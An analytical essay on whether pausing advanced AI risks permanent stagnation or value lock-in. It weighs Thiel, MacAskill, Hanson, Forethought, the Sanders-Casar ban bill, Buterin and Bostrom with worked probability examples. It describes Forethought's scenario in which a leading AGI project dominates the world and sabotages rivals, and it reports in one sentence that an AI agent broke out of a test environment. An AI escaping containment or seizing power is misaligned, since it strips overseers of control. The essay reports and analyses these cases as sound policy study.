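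The biblical evidence for the political claim is thin. Thiel often quotes 1 Thessalonians 5:3 and takes its phrase "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan. In that verse, people say these words when sudden destruction comes upon them, and no ruler appears. It could just as well be a warning against anyone who tells the public that a dangerous technology is safe. The National Catholic Reporter writes that Thiel's critics find his outlook closer to Cold War geopolitics than to traditional Christian theology. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes a statement in which Yudkowsky made a similar point by citing Christian authorities who reject Thiel's view. An atheist could accept all five political steps, so these objections don't affect them.

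Thiel repeated the lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026. According to Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting AI's unpopularity and presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government". Even if it is a step, such a government could still be very far off. National rules on chatbots don't create an authority over other countries, and Thiel would need to show why they would lead to one. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that about six hours of talks didn't deliver what they promised.

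Other critics look at what Thiel owns. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, which include AI companies and the surveillance firm Palantir. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) argues that Thiel himself fits the role, since he has extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps a state watch its citizens. The columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel directly that the Antichrist could use Palantir's tools.

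Thiel's interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check his argument where it suits him. That interest doesn't make the conclusion false, and Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere. But Thiel stresses the danger from regulators and says much less about the danger from the companies that supply them, although a world state that had to monitor every keystroke would need to buy or build something very like Palantir's products. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that if people who propose rules for AI are treated as serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Yet the details of a rule, such as who can repeal it and whether a country can withdraw, largely determine whether it could lead to the world state that Thiel fears.

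## How each side's remedy could bring about what the other fears

Some longtermists favour a far longer delay than those Thiel has attacked. They think humanity should make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend centuries or more working out what it values before it settles other stars or does anything else it can't undo. Robin Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to enforce such a delay could also make it permanent. But moving fast could turn out just as badly from the longtermists' point of view, because the winner of a race to superintelligence might be able to impose its values on everyone else.

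### The long reflection

MacAskill calls this delay the "long reflection". In *What We Owe the Future* he describes a stable world, safe from calamity, where people debate what makes a good life and a good society. Different societies would try different ways of living, people could move fairly freely between them, and free speech would help better ideas spread. Nobody would settle other stars yet. In an interview he suggested that the reflection might take 10,000 years, only 0.001% of a future lasting a billion years.

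MacAskill's plan would need some firm rules. He wants to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and suggests that international law might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. He calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if they left everything to competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win, whether or not they were good.

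If a treaty limited each country to a fifth of the world's population, the country most eager to abolish the limit would be one about to reach it, and by then it might also be the strongest. The limit would therefore work only if some authority could enforce it against the strongest country, and people would then have to worry about what else that authority might do.

The paradox is milder if the locked-in rules are mostly about procedure. A constitution that protects elections and free speech limits today's majority so that a later majority can reverse its decisions. But no procedure is neutral, and free speech puts a community that thinks blasphemy must be punished at a disadvantage. Somebody also still has to interpret the rules.

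### Why the reflection might never end

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, doubts that a society could keep its options open for centuries. Many small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as happened when cars changed cities. Preventing all such changes would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it by refusing to agree.

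Suppose 50 groups must all agree to end the reflection, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is only about 8%. If every group decided afresh each generation, the reflection would probably end within nine generations. But a group that ran the reflection and enjoyed the power might refuse every time, in which case the reflection would never end.

Ord's version is less restrictive than Hanson supposes. He wants only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would keep one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a world government could itself lock in bad values. A ban on launching starships would leave most of life alone, but Ord's examples of steps that might need to wait include genetic changes to human biology, and stopping those would mean supervising clinics everywhere. Ordinary social change, if it continued, would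 also alter the values of the people doing the reflecting, often for reasons unrelated to good arguments.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson accepts that competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that central bodies with the power to regulate competition would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people want such bodies because they are sure their own values are best and fear that those values would lose a fair fight. Hanson doesn't accuse MacAskill of this, and he thinks more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but he argues that MacAskill overlooks how dangerous the regulators would be.

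A comment in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* attributes the disagreement to values, since Hanson has little interest in making the future good by present human standards. That may explain why the long reflection doesn't appeal to him, but it doesn't answer his objection, because people who do care about present values have even more to lose if a regulator locks in the wrong ones.

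Stopping growth might also make people worse at reflecting. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that war and commerce have long punished people who misunderstood the world. Without those pressures, beliefs could spread because they were fun to hold or useful for shaming opponents. If growth stopped, the fight over a fixed amount of wealth that Thiel fears would also give people more reason to argue that they had a moral claim to what others owned.

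The essay concedes that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth, and it offers little historical evidence for its psychological claims. War has also rewarded many false beliefs. The essay is more persuasive on migration, which MacAskill hopes will reveal which societies people prefer. The United States is already so powerful that a limit on dominant countries might force it to turn migrants away, and nobody could then learn from where they wanted to live. The essay proposes that people reflect while the economy grows and settlers leave for other stars. That avoids a halt but gives up the plan's main purpose, which was to think before taking irreversible steps.

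The forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*, raises a related doubt about dividing the future into a stage for safety and a later stage for reflection. Measures that reduce existential risk often also close off moral options. For example, a worldwide surveillance system built during the first stage would settle many questions about privacy and power before the reflection began.

Better government wouldn't necessarily help. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson applies the worry to futarchy, his own proposal for governing by betting markets. More competent governments could run societies with less competition, so societies with bad goals would get worse faster. He expects societies with better goals to pull ahead eventually, but that can happen only if there is more than one society.

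### How a race could produce a single ruler

Accelerationists want to avoid central control, but a fast enough race might create it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become the government of the world without anyone planning it:

1. The project decides what its AGI will obey. The most obvious choice is its own governing board.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research, and the project soon has superintelligence.
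3. Before anyone can stop it, the project gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed.
4. The project chooses whether to share its power. Nobody else can make it do so.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project depends on outside suppliers. Forethought gives no probability and describes the note as work in progress. It considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge, because the company's own government could watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no higher authority that could do this, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips.

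The usual accelerationist answer is to have more competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* partly agrees, saying that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition does this when rivals can copy each advance before the leader makes the next. If advances in AI speed up AI research, as MacAskill expects, a lead of a few months could grow too large to close, and racing harder would make that happen sooner. A race also gives the leader less time to test its systems. Unlike a company that is a year ahead, one that is only a month ahead can't spend six months on safety and keep its lead.

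A winner could then cause the permanent stagnation that accelerationists fear. Forethought's list of moves includes stopping everyone else from developing superintelligence, through sabotage, persuasion or force. The winner would have a strong motive to do this, since a second superintelligence would be the main threat to its rule. The winner might keep innovating while banning innovation elsewhere, or stop innovating once it felt secure.

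To make this outcome less dangerous, Forethought suggests that a coalition of democracies run the first project under an explicitly temporary agreement. Each member would have a fixed number of votes based on its size. If votes instead rose with population, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might attack the project or cut corners on safety to catch up.

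The precedent for a temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Its members began with interim rules in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973, when the United States gave up its majority of the votes. So a leading power will sometimes keep a promise to renegotiate. But superintelligence, unlike satellites, might let the leading power ignore everyone else. Before anyone knew who would benefit from breaking the promise, the coalition would need to agree on how to make the AI stop obeying the old board on the agreed date.

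### The proposals of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

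That ban would also make AGI illegal. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If every country adopted this definition and kept it, AI could never fully replace the researchers lost to a shrinking population, and Jones's Empty Planet would be harder to avoid.

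The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say today's models have. The article is openly hostile to the bill, but this objection follows from the sponsors' own words. A law meant to pause some systems and ban others could ban both. Casar has since suggested a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, to last "until we have better control on the situation". That at least sets a condition for ending the ban, but it gives no way to tell whether the condition has been met.

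A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the act. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors intend the ban to be permanent, but they can't guarantee it, because a later Congress could repeal the act by an ordinary vote. By then, however, the department would have staff and a budget to defend, and supporters of repeal would have no legally built superintelligence to cite as evidence.

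The bill directs the government to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Until such a ban took effect, only Americans would have to stop, and the greater danger would be that another country took the lead and locked in its values. A worldwide ban would reduce that danger but make a permanent halt more plausible. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says a pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

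Neither outcome is imminent. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that believes this will be reluctant to stop and has good reason to want the decisive lead that Forethought describes.

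### What happens if nobody acts

How long a pause lasts may depend mostly on whether it continues when legislators do nothing. In March 2026 Sanders introduced another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to halt the construction of data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* (Washington Examiner) quotes a clause under which the halt would end only when a new law "expressly terminates the moratorium".

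Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of passing any major AI law in a given year. A moratorium that stayed in force until Congress ended it would have an even chance of lasting more than six and a half years, even if most legislators had stopped supporting it. If it instead expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, the same gridlock would leave only a 27% chance of renewal in time.

Expiry dates are only a partial answer, because legislators can renew a law out of habit or let it lapse when they still need it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that Congress passed in 1994 lapsed after ten years. If an AI pause had an expiry date, a rival would also know exactly when to be ready.

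Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed limits that would loosen gradually. As Constantin (2026) describes the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It would set the first limit according to whether people could still monitor what models do.

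A limit designed to move is much less likely to cause a permanent halt than a flat ban. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. If companies judged their own safeguards, they could pass every limit as soon as it was profitable. If an outside body judged them without a fixed standard, the limits could tighten over time and never loosen. A secret deal among the largest companies could also hold back newcomers, so the limits might protect the concentration of power that OpenAI says competition prevents.

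In September, after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came at "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop for a while without a law requiring it, but also why few will do so for long unless their rivals stop too.

The United Nations' proposal is even less detailed. Al Jazeera reported in November 2026 that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The deadline applies to the negotiations, and countries have yet to decide what they would agree to, for how long, and how they could leave. A framework for sharing information about accidents would pose little danger of permanent stagnation. But if each accident led governments to give it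 new duties, it could grow into an inspectorate with power over every large computer, which would pose a greater danger.

### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to find a policy that avoids both dangers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He agrees with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that stopping it would be harmful. But he thinks people should deliberately speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and be more careful with the rest.

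His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge claims without a central censor. If a town can filter a dangerous virus out of its air, governments have less reason to watch every biologist. If ordinary computers are hard to hack, people have less need for a powerful agency to protect them. Such defences would weaken the case for a world state by giving people less reason to demand one out of fear, while letting invention continue and many centres of power survive.

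It is hard to tell which inventions favour defence. Someone who understands how to make a vaccine may also learn how a virus could evade it, and an AI that finds flaws in software is equally useful to the people repairing them and the people exploiting them. Strong defences can also protect bad regimes. In MacAskill's example, values are locked in because star systems are easy to defend, and a dictator with perfect security on Earth would be just as hard to remove. Defensive technology spreads power only if the people a ruler wants to control can use it too.

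It might also arrive too late. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered what to do if AI advanced faster than defences. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm. If that wasn't enough, he suggested being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would apply to all chips at once, so the signers couldn't switch off their enemies' machines and keep their own running.

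This is a clever safeguard against value lock-in, because nobody could use it to gain a lead, but it does less to prevent stagnation. If all three signatures were necessary, any one body could prolong the pause forever by refusing to sign, because the chips would stay off by default.

### Keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a piece of land if development can't be undone and its benefits are uncertain. They showed that if people may learn something useful by waiting, leaving the land alone has an extra value, because they can still develop it later. Comparing average costs and benefits misses this extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

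Suppose a dam will turn out to be worth either 30 or −20, with equal chances. Building it now is worth 5 on average. If waiting a year costs 2 and reveals the dam's value, people can build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 13 on average (half of 30, minus 2), which is 8 more than building now, because people can still decide not to build.

This favours caution about AI if a pause is easy to end, but it may not be. Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck studied cases where acting and waiting are both hard to undo. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) examined pollution that builds up over time. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on cleaner power plants is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait until people know more about the damage. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing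 of environmental policy* (2000) found that these two effects pull in opposite directions, so one has to estimate which is larger to decide whether to act sooner or later.

The same is true of AI. Let a good future be worth 1, a bad value lock-in 0, and a permanent halt 0.2. Building AGI now leads to the good future 90% of the time and to the bad lock-in otherwise, so it is worth 0.9 on average. Building it after a pause succeeds 95% of the time, perhaps because researchers find and fix half of the fatal flaws. But the pause has a probability *p* of never ending. Waiting is therefore worth

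0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.95 − 0.75*p*.

This is more than 0.9 only if *p* is below 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%. A pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would be worth having, and one with a 10% chance would not, even though it would make AI safer whenever it ended. All the inputs are invented, so what matters is how the answer changes with them:

| Success if built now | Success if built later | Value of a permanent halt | Waiting is better if the chance of permanence is below |
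|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 91% | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.2 | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.2 | 45% |
| 90% | 95% | 0 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.8 | 33% |

The threshold depends heavily on how much safer the pause makes AI, so two people with the same values could disagree completely about a pause. Someone who thinks that building now would fail half the time, and that a pause would halve the danger, could accept almost an even chance of permanent stagnation, while someone who expects safety research to achieve little should accept hardly any.

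The value of a halt matters less unless life under it would be quite good. A longtermist who thinks a halted civilisation would eventually destroy itself might value it near 0, but doing so lowers the threshold only from 6.7% to 5.3%.

A pause could also fail because somebody ignores it. Suppose a reckless rival would succeed only 70% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that this rival builds AGI during the pause, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7, which is exactly 0.9. The whole benefit has gone, even if the pause is certain to end. Stricter enforcement would make this less likely, but it would probably also make the pause harder to end:

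| Policy | Chance that the rival builds first | Chance of permanence otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | None | None | 0.900 |
| Loose pause | 15% | 1% | 0.906 |
| Stricter pause | 5% | 3% | 0.916 |
| Very strict pause | 1% | 10% | 0.873 |

In this example, the best pause has moderate enforcement, and the strictest one is worse than no pause. Stricter enforcement would be worth more if the rival were more dangerous. In either case, a rule that made a strict pause easy to end would help, so how a pause can be repealed deserves as much attention as the penalties for breaking it.

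### What waiting costs people alive today

So far the example has treated a good future as equally valuable whenever it arrives. That assumption fits longtermism, but people who die during the pause never see that future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

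He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well and medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they have about 1,400. Launching immediately then increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. This figure depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years on average, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The 97% also assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, which is rarely the case.

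If people can wait for AI to become safer, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually a few years at most. The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The best launch date also depends on test results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

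This plan avoids an indefinite ban, but it requires restraint when competition would be fiercest. A developer far ahead of its rivals could pause without being overtaken, but it would also have the power that Forethought worries about. Several close rivals would have to trust each other to stop at the same time. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom contrasts his approach with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration even though they seem to want superintelligence eventually. A treaty with no end date might suit people who think an early launch would almost certainly kill everyone. But for the average person in Bostrom's model, a delay of several decades would be almost the same as never building it, because so few people alive today would survive to benefit. People who are old, sick or poor have more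 reason to take the risk early than people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom's assumptions also limit how long the pause in the worked example should last. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% therefore justifies a delay of only about two years, after which the deaths outweigh the added safety. His figures give Andreessen's complaint about the harm done by slowing AI a serious basis, though they support a short pause almost as well as no pause.

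Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation, and including them would change it. In an online note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the choice from their standpoint too, but put it off to future work that "might never get done". His earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that standpoint if they reduced existential risk. With the odds in the worked example, a longtermist could accept a 200-year pause even if each century brought a 1% risk of some other catastrophe, but should reject a two-year pause that had a 10% chance of never ending.

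## Whether both sides think this century's decisions are irreversible

A 10% chance that a pause never ends can outweigh a large gain in safety, but only for someone who thinks "never" is a real possibility. It is easy to assume that everyone in this dispute does, since one side talks about values that rule for good and the other about progress that stops for good. But the belief that this century's decisions can't be undone combines four separate claims:

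1. Civilisation could enter a state that lasts for millions of years or more.
2. It could enter such a state this century.
3. What people choose now affects which state it enters.
4. People can predict which choices will help.

A fatalist who expects every AGI to end up with the same values can believe a permanent state is near and see no point in trying to influence it. Someone who thinks history is unpredictable, like the weather, can believe today's choices will matter for millions of years but that nobody can tell which ones will help. Even a person who gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only a 41% chance.

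### Who accepts which claim

In this table, "silent" means the person's main text on the subject doesn't raise the claim. "Unclear" means the remarks quoted so far don't show whether the person accepts the claim, though they may have made this clear elsewhere.

| | A state could last for millions of years | It could begin this century | Choices now affect which state arrives | People can predict which choices help |
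|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Yes. AGI could enforce a constitution "indefinitely" | Yes. He finds it "reasonably likely" in our lifetimes | Yes. It may matter whether the US or China comes to dominate | Yes, well enough to change the future's expected value |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Yes, once AGI exists | Only if AGI arrives in time | Yes, by implication. Founders choose the values to preserve | Not part of their argument, which is about feasibility |
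| Verdon | Extinction could. A static society would lose to adaptive ones | Silent | Yes. People can help adaptation or suppress it | Broadly, yes: protect variety. But precise control is "practically impossible" |
| Andreessen | Doubtful. Americans can build reactors "anytime we decide we want to" | Silent | Yes for lives and wealth. Silent on permanent effects | Yes. More technology can solve any material problem |
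| Thiel | Unclear. He fears a world state with "no escape", but says the biblical one fails | He sees signs of a world state already | Yes, by implication. He wants people to resist it | Unclear |
| Hanson | Yes, for perhaps a billion years, but not for ever | Doubtful. He is sceptical of a sudden AI takeover | Yes. Strong regulators could make values converge sooner | In part. He warns against central power |
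| Cowen | Unclear. He expected the great stagnation to end | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only MacAskill clearly accepts all four claims. The accelerationists are surest that choices matter and least clear about permanence. Verdon doesn't think a static society could last. But according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, he and a colleague consider the loss of all consciousness the worst possible outcome, and e/acc supporters admit that new technology makes it easier to bring about. So he seems to accept that extinction could be permanent, but fearing extinction is different from fearing permanent stagnation.

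### The hinge of history

The longtermist belief in a decisive period owes much to Derek Parfit. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be "the most important in human history", and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In a talk at Oxford in 2015 he suggested that this period might be the most critical in the history of the universe, because humans may be the only beings who could found a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. But he meant a few centuries, not one, and in print he asserted the claim without arguing for it.

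MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes two views that could support Parfit's hinge claim. On the "time of perils" view, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall if humanity survives the next few centuries. On the value lock-in view, people will soon invent a technology that lets them make their values permanent. But MacAskill concludes that the hinge claim is "quite unlikely to be true".

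MacAskill defined influence as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. He asked how likely we are to be among the million most influential people who will ever live. If we reason as though we were chosen at random from a trillion trillion people, the chance is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplied the odds by about ten million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies them by about three, and the arguments for lock-in are informal. MacAskill thought that when informal arguments lead to such an unlikely conclusion, a mistake in the reasoning is the better explanation.

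One of his examples of that mistake is Li Si, a minister who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rest of China and called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin completed the conquest in 221 BC, and the dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. But other dynasties repeatedly rebuilt a unified empire over the next two thousand years. Li Si was badly wrong about how secure his regime would be, but he may have been right that the moment mattered. His case casts more doubt on people's ability to predict what will last than on the existence of decisive moments.

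MacAskill thought the best argument on Parfit's side was how unusual today's growth is. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief compared with a long future, and it is when people are most likely to discover a technology that decides how that future goes. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a 10,000-year period of fast growth, and that chance is spread evenly, each century in the period has a 0.1% chance. This is 10,000 times the chance for a random century in the next billion years, but still too low to be confident that ours is the most influential.

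The low starting probability also depends on how one states the claim. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill assumes an enormous future population, when Parfit's point was that there might not be one. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential is at least one in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

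This correction strengthens the case for fearing extinction much more than the case for fearing lock-in. A regime that preserved its values for millions of years could rule over trillions of people, so *N* would be large and the starting probability would stay tiny. Someone who fears lock-in would do better to reply that we aren't in the position of a random person. Someone has to be alive when the first AGI appears, and people who can see it coming know something about their place in history. How much they know depends on how strong the arguments are that AGI makes lock-in possible, so the starting probability can't settle the matter alone.

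MacAskill also argued that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most existential risks, and held moral views that most people now find appalling. That person would have done better to leave money to us. By the same reasoning, we should leave our money to future people who know more. At 5% interest, it would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. Mogensen replies that the distinction between spending and investing is too unclear to support this argument. In MacAskill's terms, persuading people to become altruists counts as investing, but shaping a religion's values seems to count as spending. Leaving money to future people also fails if a lock-in happens before they can act.

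### A third of the variance

By 2025 MacAskill sounded much more like Parfit. In an essay for Forethought, he estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century.

Suppose the future will be either very good (worth 1) or worthless (worth 0), and both now look equally likely. The variance is then 0.25. Cutting it by a third leaves about 0.167, which is the variance if an informed observer in 2100 gives the good outcome either a 79% or a 21% chance. The future would then lean strongly one way without being settled. But the variance would also fall by a third, on average, if there were a one-in-three chance that the century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. The estimate alone can't distinguish between these very different beliefs about irreversibility.

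The claim is bold in either case. The expected reductions over all future centuries can't add up to more than today's variance, so at most three centuries can each be expected to remove a third of it. In a future of a billion years, a randomly chosen century has at best a three in ten million chance of being one of them. MacAskill's reasoning against Parfit therefore also applies to his own estimate.

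The two essays don't strictly contradict each other. In 2020 he was asking how much good people can do with their resources, and a century could settle a great deal even if most people living in it had no useful way to affect the result. His later confidence rests largely on AGI coming soon. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and 77% by 2045. But these forecasts cover only when AGI will arrive. The step from AGI to a permanent state still depends on the informal arguments he had once thought too weak.

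### Whether effects wash out

MacAskill was answering the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. If an improvement has a 10% chance of disappearing each century, it lasts ten centuries on average, a tiny fraction of a billion years. But if there is even a 1% chance that it never disappears, its expected duration over those billion years is 100,000 centuries. The objection holds only if permanence is almost impossible, or if we can't tell good permanent effects from bad ones, so that the chance of locking in a benefit is cancelled out by an equal chance of locking in an equally large harm.

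Many longtermists accept the objection but make an exception for extinction, because it is irreversible. MacAskill replies that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If these replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. To value preventing extinction as highly as they do, longtermists must believe that our civilisation would be better than its replacements.

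An AI takeover raises the same problem, since the AI would probably build a civilisation. Anyone who expects that civilisation to be worse is already predicting how values will affect the distant future. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that prediction but refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a good argument against making an exception for extinction, but it won't persuade a sceptic who doubts all predictions about the distant future.

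Robin Hanson expects aliens to matter sooner, writing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power dominating the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". A billion years still satisfies the definition of lock-in, so he is mostly objecting to the word "forever". His more damaging complaint is that MacAskill is far too confident that anything like a sudden leap by one AI will happen soon. Hanson thinks such a leap is the only scenario in *What We Owe the Future* that could produce a world ruler with stable values.

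### What remains without lock-in

Holden Karnofsky, who called this the most important century, argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that most of his case would survive even if lock-in were impossible. Advanced AI could still replace humans as the main force in world events, so this would be our last chance to shape that change, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. On this view, an event can be irreversible without determining what comes after it, just as the first farmers permanently changed human life without determining who would rule Rome.

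Karnofsky also describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they liked. Competition might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings, which people could have predicted even though nobody chose it. Or the future might remain truly open, perhaps because people had taken steps to prevent the other two. He argues that if this century determines which of these happens, it is decisive even if the future stays open.

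He suspects that openness would be the hardest to keep, because an open society can close itself off at any time and may never reopen once it has locked in its values. If the chance of closing were 1% per century, an open society would have an even chance of closing within 6,900 years. But this weakens the case for urgency. If the danger recurs every century for thousands of years, our century needn't be special, unless the technology for lock-in arrives now and the first people to have it use it.

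### A universe that favours growth

Verdon's theory seems to rule out the permanent defeat that accelerationists fear. He writes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, or disorder. In his theory, life, intelligence and capitalism are products of this tendency, and e/acc aims to follow "the will of the universe". If growth is favoured that strongly, a government can delay it but not stop it permanently.

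The physics supports much less than this. The result Verdon relies on compares a process with its exact reverse. Roughly, a process that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e<sup>*Q*/*kT*</sup> times as likely as its reverse, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. When *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. That helps explain why eggs don't unscramble, but it doesn't compare a growing civilisation with a stagnant one. A stagnant society that burned the same amount of coal every year for a million years would also release heat irreversibly. So the theorem gives accelerationists no reason to expect growth rather than stagnation.

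Even if Verdon is right that the universe tends toward growth, he could still fear permanent defeat for humanity, because that growth might come from another species or happen on another planet. His warning that a "static equilibrium" leads to catastrophic failure fits this reading, since a society that stopped adapting would die out rather than stay frozen. Or he might fear only delay. Many Marxists thought capitalism was certain to fall and still worked hard to hasten its fall, and an accelerationist can treat growth the same way. Both readings explain the movement's urgency without assuming that stagnation could be locked in, but on both, a temporary ban would be less bad than a permanent one.

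### One ideology or two

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that longtermism and accelerationism are versions of one ideology. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig, Torres calls the quarrel between effective accelerationism and effective altruism a "family dispute" and says the two would lie about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across.

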